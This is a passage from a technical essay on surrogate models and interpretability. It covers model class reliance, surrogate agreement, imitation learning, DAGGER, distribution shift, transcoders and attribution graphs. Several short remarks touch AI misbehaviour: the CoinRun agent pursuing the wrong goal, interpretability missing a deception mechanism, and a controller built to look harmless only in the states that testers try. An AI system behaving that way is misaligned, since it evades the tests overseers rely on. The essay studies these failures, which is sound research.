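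Small decision trees allow a more direct approach. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists every sparse tree whose performance is close to the best. One can then compute an input's importance in each tree and find the lowest and highest values. If there are too many trees to list, a random sample gives an estimate.

Separate ranges for each input don't show which values occur together. In the last row of the table, two surrogates have a reliance of 5.0 on B, but one hardly relies on A, while the other relies on A very heavily and has a negative coefficient for B. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) therefore records each good model's reliance on all the inputs as a single point and studies the cloud of points. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) makes a different objection, that a range lists the possible values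 but doesn't estimate the importance. Its method accounts for an input's importance in all the models of a Rashomon set. The paper also reports that existing measures computed over such sets are unstable.

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a proprietary model that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend and that they couldn't run themselves. Using public criminal records from Broward County, Florida, they fitted flexible models to the COMPAS scores and computed how much a model could rely on race and sex while still predicting the scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

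This conclusion rests on the stated assumption that at least one good model in the class relies on these inputs to the same degree as COMPAS does. The assumption fails for linear surrogates of the heating controller, which uses the product of price and tank level. Shuffling the price doesn't change the error of any linear surrogate, whatever its coefficient for price, because price is uncorrelated with the output and with the other inputs. The range for price therefore runs from 1 to 1 at any tolerance. This is the narrowest possible range, but it wrongly indicates that the controller doesn't rely on price. Model class reliance protects the owner from an arbitrary choice within a class of models, but it can't reveal reliance that every model in the class misses.

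### Comparing the rankings of many surrogates

Engineers who work with slow simulations have the same difficulty and have begun to treat agreement between surrogates as a test. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) fitted 16 kinds of surrogate to a simulation of residential segregation, in which agents move whenever too many of their neighbours belong to another type. Its five inputs are the number of types, the population density, the agents' intolerance, the size of the map and how far the agents can see. The surrogates predicted whether the agents ever settle and how thinly each type ends up spread among other types and empty cells. The researchers trained each surrogate on 50 settings of the inputs, with five runs per setting, and tested it on another 150.

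To compare explanations, Saves and colleagues computed Shapley attributions for every surrogate and measured how well the rankings agreed, using a score from the study of search engines called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. For one state, sort the inputs by the size of their attributions, divide each size by a discount that grows with its rank, and add up the results:

DCG = the sum over ranks j of (size of the attribution at rank j) / log2(j + 1).

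The discount is 1 for the first place, 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third, so mistakes near the top lower the score the most. NDCG is one model's sum divided by a reference model's sum, averaged over the states. In the usual version, both sums use the reference's sizes and only the order differs, so identical rankings score 1. The result depends on which model is the reference, so Saves and colleagues compute it with each model as the reference and take the mean.

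A surrogate can get a high NDCG even if it ranks the inputs in the wrong order. Suppose the reference attributions are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. Swapping the last two inputs gives 0.96, swapping the first two gives 0.87, and reversing the whole order still gives 0.68. With two sensors, A and B, a surrogate that uses only B scores 0.63 against one that uses only A, which is the lowest score possible with two inputs. The measure also ignores signs, as Saves and colleagues note, so a surrogate that reversed the sign of every attribution would score a perfect 1.

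The 16 surrogates fell into two groups. In the first group, which included the linear model, the Gaussian process and the random forest, intolerance dominated predictions of whether agents settle, and density dominated predictions of how they end up spread. The second group, which included the decision tree, gradient boosting and the neural networks, gave more weight to local effects, such as how map size affects the spread.

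The groups overlap in accuracy. In predicting whether the agents settle, the linear model and gradient boosting, which belong to different groups, both had a correlation of 0.82 between predicted and actual outcomes. In predicting the spread, a polynomial surrogate from the second group had a slightly lower error than the Gaussian process from the first, 7.84 against 8.22. Each surrogate had only 50 settings to learn from, so its predictions for other settings depended on its form. Correlated inputs can't explain the difference between the groups, because the settings were chosen to cover the input space evenly. Saves and colleagues conclude that in most cases their explanations describe the surrogate rather than the segregation model.

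They still defend agreement between surrogates as a filter. Pairs with more similar predictions also tended to have more similar attributions, with correlations across all pairs between 0.27 and 0.92, depending on the measures compared. They argue that if several very different surrogates agree on both predictions and attributions, it is unlikely that all of them have picked up the same artefact.

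Agreement among surrogates is reasonable evidence against artefacts peculiar to one kind of surrogate, but much weaker evidence against errors with a common cause. If the owner drops sensor A before fitting anything, all 16 surrogates will agree on B. Saves and colleagues never compared the surrogates' attributions with the simulation's own, because a single run can take up to 30 minutes and Shapley values need thousands of runs. A controller usually produces its output in a fraction of a second, so run time is no reason for its owner to skip that comparison.

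In the same work, a surrogate of a hybrid-electric aircraft design had an error of only 1.42% on 700 held-out designs. But for inputs with very little influence on fuel mass, the plotted effect sometimes rose and then fell. Saves and colleagues think these trends are probably artefacts of the surrogate and advise against interpreting them.

### Learned agents and the wrong input

Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert's actions from recorded examples, so the network is in effect a surrogate of the expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from video showing a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light and never learn to look for pedestrians, although the light is a result of braking, not a reason for it.

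"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes networks trained to imitate an expert on simulated control tasks and Atari games. Some of the networks also received the expert's previous action as an input, which predicts the next action well because experts often repeat their last action. Networks trained with and without this input all reached almost zero error on held-out examples from the expert. When they took control, those with the extra input either needed far more training data to do as well as those without it or never came close to the expert. Because held-out fit was nearly perfect either way, it couldn't be used to choose the inputs. The paper's remedy was to train a single network that could work with many different subsets of the inputs, and then to choose among the subsets by asking the expert about selected states or by letting the network act and observing the reward.

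CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. A surrogate that heads for the coin and one that heads for the end would have had exactly the same fidelity on the training levels, and would have differed only in states outside the training set. Because the two positions were perfectly correlated in training, each had a total effect of zero once the other was known, and no fit to those levels could have shown that the agent relied on either one.

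The same work included an agent that learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. In 2023, other researchers studied a similar agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers fitted regressions to predict which it would do, using distances between the cheese, the corner and the "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. These distances are correlated, and a reader objected that even the signs of the coefficients might be misleading.

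In reply, the researchers refitted the regression with different selections from a larger set of variables and counted how often each coefficient changed sign. The coefficients for the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured in steps and in a straight line, never changed sign. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times, and those for the other variables changed sign often. A second set of 10,000 runs showed the same pattern, except that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not predict the outcome in some regressions.

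If a coefficient keeps its sign whichever other listed variables are in the regression, its sign probably isn't just the result of leaving one of them out. The coefficient could still reflect the effect of an unlisted variable. The network receives an image of the maze and no distances, so the regressions support a claim about the mazes in which the agent reaches the cheese, and only indirectly support a claim about what the network computes.

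## On which states the fit was measured

Every fidelity score is an average over a set of states. If an input never changes in those states, the score can't reflect how the controller uses it. In much the same way, the training levels in CoinRun couldn't show which goal the agent was pursuing.

Suppose the owner recorded her heating controller while she was on a fixed tariff, with the price at its average level throughout. The term 0.4 x3 x4 was then zero in every state, and the controller's output was exactly 0.8 x1 + 0.447 x2. Her linear surrogate has an R-squared of 1 on these records, without using price or tank level. Later she moves to a tariff that changes every hour. Neither the controller nor the surrogate has changed, but R-squared drops to 0.84. If prices swing more widely still, it drops further:

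| Standard deviation of the price | R-squared of the same surrogate | Total effect of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed tariff) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

In every row, an input missing from the surrogate has a total effect of at most 1 − R-squared. In the first row, this proves that the price has no effect over the recorded states, but not that it will have none over next year's.

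A constant input can also distort what the surrogate shows about other inputs. If the fixed tariff had been one standard deviation above average, the owner's surrogate would have been 0.8 x1 + 0.447 x2 + 0.4 x4, again with an R-squared of 1. She would have concluded that a fuller tank raises the heating. But with a tariff one standard deviation below average, a fuller tank lowers the heating by the same amount, and the R-squared of that surrogate is only 0.36.

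### Where the states come from

Most people score a surrogate on states that the controller visited. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, a 2026 paper, is typical. It fits trees to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and measures agreement on 20,000 held-out pairs. But agreement on held-out states from the same episodes doesn't show how well a tree would agree with the controller in kinds of states the episodes never reached.

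A controller also influences which states it visits, and this can hide the input it uses most. A good heating controller keeps the room close to its target, so the temperature error hardly varies. If the standard deviation of that error falls from 1 to 0.25 while the other inputs vary as before, its total effect falls from 0.64 to 0.10, below those of the cold outside (0.50), the price (0.40) and the tank level (0.40). The controller still responds to each degree of error as it did before, but the temperature error now appears to matter least.

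If the surrogate controlled the system, it would visit different states from the original controller, even if it performed well. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart, and a decision tree fitted to that network. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes. But the network held the pole almost still near the vertical, while the tree switched rapidly between strong pushes, so the pole rocked between two angles. The paper compares the two models' actions on the same recorded states, which wouldn't show the rocking.

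A third option is to draw states that cover the input space, whether or not any controller would reach them. This works for four inputs but quickly becomes impractical as the number grows. For the battery controller with 21 inputs, trying just a high and a low value of each input in every combination would take about two million states. In *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning* (2025), states from the paths of trained agents gave better surrogates of simulators than evenly spread states did, though the advantage was less clear in small environments. Including agents trained to seek out varied states was important.

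Any choice of states leaves some regions thinly covered. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) compares two surrogates of a heated fluid. The surrogate trained on random actions could not predict the two-cell flow that appears once a controller performs well. The one trained on a learning controller's actions could predict that flow, but was less accurate for the four-cell flow at the start. Both surrogates model the fluid rather than a controller, but the owner faces the same trade-off when she chooses her states.

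### Why errors compound, and what DAGGER does about it

When a surrogate runs in place of the controller, its small errors add up because they lead to states that the controller never reaches. This happened with the jointed pole.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let ε be the share of the controller's own states in which the surrogate picks a different action, and let T stand, in this one calculation, for the number of steps in a run. The chance of at least one mistake in a run is at most Tε. After the first mistake, the surrogate may be in unfamiliar states and get every remaining step wrong, which is at most T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

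T × Tε = T²ε.

A surrogate that agrees with the controller 99.9% of the time on the controller's own states averages 0.1 mistakes per 100-step run on those states, but can average up to 10 when it runs in the controller's place. The number of mistakes can come within a factor of about two of this limit. Ross and colleagues cite a task in which each prediction depends on the previous one, so an error persists until another error reverses it. Their formula for that task gives 4.7 mistakes per run for the same agreement and length.

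Errors can compound more severely when actions are continuous, as in heating. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as milder for discrete actions, where fitting with a different measure of error may be enough to stop the damage from growing with the length of the run.

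Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAGGER, short for dataset aggregation. It goes as follows:

1. Run the controller, record its states and actions, and fit a surrogate.
2. Put the surrogate in charge and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the controller what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to the earlier data, fit a new surrogate to everything, and go back to step 2.
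5. After a set number of rounds, keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the controller can take some of the actions itself, so that a poor first surrogate doesn't visit only irrelevant states. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds and data, at least one surrogate's error on the states it visits is close to the lowest error that any surrogate of that type could achieve on the states from all rounds. That lowest error may still be large for a very simple type of surrogate, such as the owner's linear model.

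Ross and colleagues tested DAGGER on a racing game. A linear model steered a kart from a small image of the track, and a human driver served as the expert. When they trained the model only on the driver's laps, more laps didn't help, because the laps were all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. With DAGGER, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of each move, and it always jumped well before an obstacle. A model trained only on the planner's own games often got stuck right against an obstacle, because the data contained no such position. The other methods, which let the model influence the states in its training data, eventually learned to get unstuck. Because the planner's own games don't include positions right against an obstacle, a surrogate fitted to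 them can't explain what the planner would do there.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAGGER to turn an agent's policy into a decision tree, as the first step in explaining it. DAGGER also helps the heating owner, because the room temperature varies more when a clumsy surrogate is in charge, and the controller's answers then show how strongly it responds to those changes. But a surrogate short enough to read has only a few terms, and some of them may end up describing states the controller would never reach.

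### Matching the states to the claim

The right states depend on what the owner wants to claim.

| Claim | States on which to measure the fit |
|---|---|
| This input matters in everyday operation | States the controller visits, with whole episodes held out |
| The surrogate predicts how a whole morning's heating will go | States the surrogate reaches when it is in charge |
| The controller never uses this input, or always heats more when it rises | States that vary every input over the full range in the claim |
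| The controller responds properly to a fault | States with that fault, scored separately |

The same surrogate can have very different scores depending on the states used to measure its fit. When the controller keeps the temperature error down to a standard deviation of 0.25, the owner's linear model has an R-squared of 0.60 rather than 0.84. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the states are reported with it.

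A wide range of states can also include some that the controller wasn't trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it rests on input changes that the model was trained to handle. By that standard, a neural network's response to a 40-degree room in January is little evidence of how it normally works. But if a broken thermometer could report 40 degrees, the owner needs to know how the network would respond, regardless of its training. She can include such states and score them separately from ordinary ones.

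### Carrying a result over to new states

Panin gives a limit for someone who measured the fit on one distribution of states and wants to draw conclusions about another. It applies to the gap between the controller's and the surrogate's sensitivity index for an input, with both indices computed on the new states:

gap ≤ d × (root mean squared error on the old states) / (standard deviation of the surrogate's output on the new states).

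The factor d is the most by which the change of distribution can multiply the root mean square of any function. We can compute the mean square on the new states from the old ones by weighting each old state by the ratio of its new frequency to its old frequency. In the worst case, all the error lies in the states where this ratio is largest, so d is the square root of the largest ratio.

For example, suppose 40% of hours next winter are freezing and nothing else about freezing or mild hours changes. The surrogate has a root mean squared error of 0.1 on the old records, and its output will have a standard deviation of 1 next winter.

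| Share of freezing hours in the old records | d | Largest possible gap in an index |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 20 | no limit |
| None | infinite | no limit |

The calculated gap in the fourth row is 2, which rules out nothing. Because the records contain no freezing hours, the surrogate could be wrong about every freezing hour without affecting its score. The fixed tariff creates the same problem, because every price other than the average had a frequency of zero.

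The limit can also fail after a small change. If an input is normally distributed and its standard deviation rises by 1%, extreme values become more common by a factor that grows without bound as the values get more extreme, so d is infinite. A slight shift in the mean has the same effect. Panin assumes that d is finite, so in practice the old states must already cover the new ones reasonably well.

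The owner doesn't need the inequality if she can write down plausible states for next winter, because she can run her controller on them and measure the fit directly.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied this problem in language models. They simplified one part of a trained network at a time and checked whether the simplified network still behaved like the original, first on familiar inputs and then on new kinds of input.

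The networks were small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to weight the earlier positions in a sequence when making its next prediction. It computes two lists of numbers for each position, a query and a key, and gives the most weight to the earlier positions whose keys best match the current query.

The first task was to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 200,000 sequences and scored predictions only for closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening partners. The networks were perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth, and the second used it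 to find the latest unmatched opening bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the queries and keys vary most, and discarded the rest.
- **Clusters.** They sorted queries and keys into groups and replaced each one with the centre of its group.
- **One-hot attention.** They made the network attend only to the single best-matching position.

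The directions and clusters were chosen using 1,000 training sequences, while one-hot attention required no data. With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, their predictions often differed. The original still got nearly all of the new patterns right, so anyone who judged it by the simplified version would have underestimated it.

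One-hot attention, by contrast, matched the original closely on familiar and new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. An explanation based on it would have overstated the original's accuracy. A surrogate can thus match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

An analysis of the errors suggests that the versions with fewer dimensions went wrong because they kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost some of the finer differences between depths. With eight dimensions, the simplified network did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, which the original could often handle. The original may encode greater depths partly in directions that vary little in the training data, which a method that keeps the directions with the most variance would drop. Friedman and colleagues think that including unfamiliar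 data when choosing the directions might narrow the gap, but some features might still vary too little for the method to keep.

The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained these networks on about 200,000 Java functions. Each network had four layers, with four separate attention mechanisms, called heads, in each layer. They reduced the dimensions of one head at a time. The simplified network agreed with the original consistently more often on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but deeper nesting in the Java code made no noticeable difference. The gaps between Java and the other languages were larger for closing brackets and for names repeated from earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one head that appeared to copy earlier text lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

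In a third task, turning simple instructions into commands, fidelity showed no visible drop when the test combined a familiar word in new ways, and a small but consistent drop when the sequences were longer. So fidelity often falls on new inputs, but not always. The networks were small, and none was a controller. Still, near-perfect agreement on familiar brackets did not reveal the errors on new ones, and the owner makes the mistake of expecting such agreement to carry over when she relies on her fixed-tariff records.

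Researchers later found similar failures in larger models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied circuits, the subsets of a model's components identified as responsible for a task. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled. They found circuits for several versions of each task, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on one another's versions. Both circuits carried over to the other's version in only 43 of 136 pairs. In one task, the prompt listed which object was in which box. A circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

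*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem for transcoders, simplified stand-ins for part of a network's layer. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models behave during training, recommends testing an explanation on data where the supposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts no longer do. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of this kind.

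### Rare states that matter most

Even if the records include every kind of state, an average can hide large errors in the rare ones. A surrogate that misses only the fault alarm, which is on in one state out of 10,000, has an R-squared of 0.9975, even though it is wrong by five standard deviations of the normal output whenever the alarm is on.

The owner may not have recorded any alarms. A sample of 2,000 independent states has an 82% chance of containing none, and she would need about 30,000 states for a 95% chance of at least one. It is much quicker to take a few hundred recorded states, switch the alarm on in each, and run the controller again. VIPER also helps by favouring states where a mistake would be serious, but only among the states that come up while it is collecting data.

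Simplification may do the most damage in unusual cases. Friedman and colleagues compare their results with those of Hooker and colleagues (2019), who removed connections from image classifiers to make them smaller. The smaller networks lost accuracy mainly on a subset of images, which people also tended to find harder to classify.

An average can also hide two different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues looked for a single circuit using an even mixture of addition problems and questions about objects in boxes. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, about as good as or better than the circuits found for each task separately. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the combined circuit was evidently made up of parts of both. Likewise, a controller might rely on price in summer and weather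 in winter, and a surrogate fitted to the whole year could blend the two. Scoring each season separately would help reveal this.

To score groups of states separately, someone must first think of the right groups. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers find no mechanism for deception in a simplified version of a language model, and can conclude only that they found none in that version. Someone could even build a controller to look harmless in the states that testers are likely to try.

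## Surrogates for the inside of a neural network

A surrogate can also stand in for just part of a network. People who study language models fit such surrogates to find out which internal features lead to an output. If a model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport with "basketball", they may want to know whether it used an internal feature that represents him. Their problem is much like the heating owner's, because they are making a claim about the original based on a readable surrogate that fits it incompletely.

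### Transcoders and replacement models

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. Both read from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each position, and add their results to it. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, and a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret.

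A transcoder is a surrogate for one MLP. It receives the same input and predicts the MLP's output in two steps:

activations = f(E × input + e)

predicted output = D × activations + d

E and D are tables of weights, e and d are constants, and f sets most of the activations to zero. The first step computes how active each of a very large number of features is. The second multiplies each active feature's fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds up the results. Training penalises the squared error of the prediction, and also the amount of activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

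*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If a network repeats nearly the same feature across several layers, the transcoder can represent it once.

A replacement model uses the transcoder's prediction in place of every MLP. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token (a word or piece of a word). Its normalised error was about 11.5%, roughly equivalent to an R-squared of 0.88. Yet the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts.

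One reason is that the errors compound. During training, the transcoder receives the original network's residual stream, but in the replacement model it receives a stream altered by earlier errors. Errors compound in the same way when a surrogate takes over from a controller. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an image model. Replacing only the late layers kept performance close to the original's, but replacing all layers at all positions degraded it.

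### An exact match on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt and freeze the attention patterns, and the numbers by which the network rescales its residual stream, at the values from that run. At every layer and position, they also add an error term equal to the MLP's actual output minus the transcoder's prediction. If the MLP outputs 5.0 and the transcoder predicts 4.4, the error term is 0.6. The local replacement model then reproduces all the original's outputs on that prompt exactly.

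The exact match is not evidence that the two models work the same way. The owner of the heating controller could also get an exact match in any one state by adding an error term to her surrogate, 0.8 x1 + 0.447 x2. When price and tank level are both 1, that term is 0.4. It stays at 0.4 when the price changes, so the corrected surrogate still does not respond to price. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it further away. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

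The local replacement model yields an attribution graph, a diagram of how the prompt's tokens activate features, how these activate other features, and how those raise or lower the probability of an output. Error terms appear in the graph as nodes that influence others but have no explanation themselves. Two scores measure how much of the graph avoids them:

- **Completeness** is the share of influence that nodes receive from features and tokens rather than from error terms, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the output.
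- **Replacement** is the share of influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the tokens without starting at an error term.

On one sample prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, one for each MLP, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score can fall much faster than completeness because it compounds along a path. If features explain 80% of the influence at each step, 64% remains after two steps and 41% after four. Cross-layer transcoders tend to give shorter paths. On another prompt, their average path length was 2.3, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

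Neither score measures how well the graph matches the original network's workings, but a low score means that much of the computation is unexplained. When a model refused an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace why it refused. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier method in which removing some of the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the readable part of the circuit depended on computation that the method had not explained.

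Ameisen and colleagues tested the mechanisms by changing features and comparing the effects. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of disabling the first feature in the original network. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original network, which had matched perfectly beforehand. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over further layers.

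Some broader claims still held up. In Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed but the size stayed about right, as expected if the paths are separate. The new digit is what 9 + 9 would give, but suppressing the feature for 9 produced 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The transcoder for this model had a normalised error of 21.7%, so a qualitative claim based on a fairly poor surrogate passed a test, although exact predictions based on it were unreliable.

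Such tests can also be too easy to pass. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, their method nearly guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next. A real test has to check whether the indirect effects further along the path also appear.

### Why one study found 50% agreement and another 98.7%

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much better match in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how language models store and retrieve facts about a user. They replaced the MLPs of Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model, with per-layer transcoders of 163,840 features each. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 98.7% of prompts.

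Per-layer transcoders are unlikely to explain the better result, because in Anthropic's comparison they matched the original model less often than cross-layer ones. The prompts probably matter more. Anthropic's test used varied text and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%, to exclude uninteresting ones. When other tokens are almost as likely as the top one, a small error can change which token comes first. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three fixed tasks, all ending partway through a prescribed format. In one task, the model only had to choose between adding, updating, deleting and leaving a stored fact. When the model is confident in one of a few options, its choice can stay the same despite much larger errors. They also don't specify whether they froze attention during this test. Freezing it would have kept one source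 of compounding errors out of the replacement model.

The sample is also small. With 150 prompts, the difference between 98.7% and the 97.3% reported for two larger models is two prompts (148 versus 146).

In the 0.6B model, Mao and colleagues found that disabling the ten main features for managing memories changed the output far more than disabling random features did, but they detected no such difference for extracting and retrieving facts. They argue that the 98.7% agreement rules out a poor transcoder as the explanation for this null result. That seems too strong, because a transcoder could match the outputs while spreading one of the network's mechanisms over hundreds of transcoder features, and disabling ten of those might have little effect. They found something like this in the 8B model, where the effect for extracting facts rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when they disabled 100 features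 instead of 10.

### Better reconstruction, wrong features

When a network's features are known, we can measure directly whether a surrogate that fits well recovers them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this with a transcoder whose normalised error was only 0.01, equivalent to an R-squared of about 0.99. The vectors that its features write to the output had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, halfway between a perfect match and no relation. A surrogate can therefore closely match a network's output even when its individual features are noticeably wrong.

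Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compare transcoders with a much simpler surrogate that keeps only the most active neurons of the original MLP, about 50 at a time. On its own, this surrogate performs very poorly, with an error larger than the variance of the MLP's output. With a single trained linear correction, it still reconstructs the output substantially worse than the transcoders do, but it keeps the network's final predictions closer to the original's than the transcoders do, as measured by KL divergence. So some of a transcoder's gain in reconstruction makes no difference to the model's behaviour.

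They also compared each transcoder's Jacobian with that of the original MLP. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Transcoders matched the original's Jacobian mainly through features that closely resembled a single neuron. The other features matched it poorly and also varied between training runs. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron-like features had a close counterpart in a second run, compared with about 9% of the rest. Two runs with a similar fit can therefore give different lists of features, which is again the problem of equally good surrogates.

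The remaining features may still be useful, because a feature can detect a real concept in the text without playing the role in the network's computation that the transcoder assigns to it. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the selected neuron almost never did.

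### Olah's toy model

An informal note from Anthropic shows how a wrong feature can arise. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls a replacement mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanisms as the original. He chose an original so simple that its mechanism is obvious. It takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

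where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each number has its own pair of neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, and no output depends on any other input. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data finds almost exactly the original's features.

Olah then adds one special data point, p, which is 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, and repeats it many times. The transcoder now learns an extra feature of the form

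p × ReLU(λ(x1 + x2 + x3) − b).

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, this feature is active only when the first three numbers add up to more than 2. At p they add up to 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and writes the correct answer, 1 in each of the first three places. The transcoder has memorised p, although the original treats p like any other input.

A memorising feature forms only if the data point p recurs in the training data and training penalises activity. The original mechanism needs three active features to handle p, while the memorising feature handles it alone, so the penalty favours memorisation. Olah varied p's share of the data and the strength of the penalty, and found that the product of the two determined whether memorising features formed. One appeared even when p made up only 5% of the data, and the ordinary features for the first three numbers had shifted to be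 inactive at p.

The output at p is right, but the slopes are wrong. If x1 falls from 1 to 0.9, the original returns 0.9, 1 and 1 in the first three places. The memorising feature on its own returns 0.9 in all three. The two tables of slopes at p, for the first three inputs and outputs, are:

| | Original: x1 | x2 | x3 | Memorising feature: x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
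| Output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah therefore adds a penalty for the squared difference between the two Jacobians, which is 6 in this example because six slopes are off by 1. This is the same idea as Sobolev training. Olah also saves computation by comparing how the two models respond to a small change in a random direction, which gives the same penalty, up to a constant factor, when averaged over many directions. With the penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers were still slightly off.

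Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting, and he lists some difficulties with the method. A transcoder might match the slopes artificially by learning features with large weights that are barely active, since these change the slopes while adding almost no activity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. Olah believes real networks spread features over neurons that are also used for other features, which adds many small slopes to the Jacobian that aren't worth reproducing. His experiment shows that a slope penalty works on one toy problem, where the right answer was known in advance.

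The two conditions are also common outside language models, because a controller's records often repeat some states and people favour short surrogates. A decision tree might well use a branch for a repeated state even if the controller has no special rule for it.

### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

Olah thought that a transcoder had limited freedom to invent mechanisms because it had to match the network's intermediate results one layer at a time. He noted that two sorting programs with identical memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that this safeguard can fail when features can write to later layers.

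The researchers built a small network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

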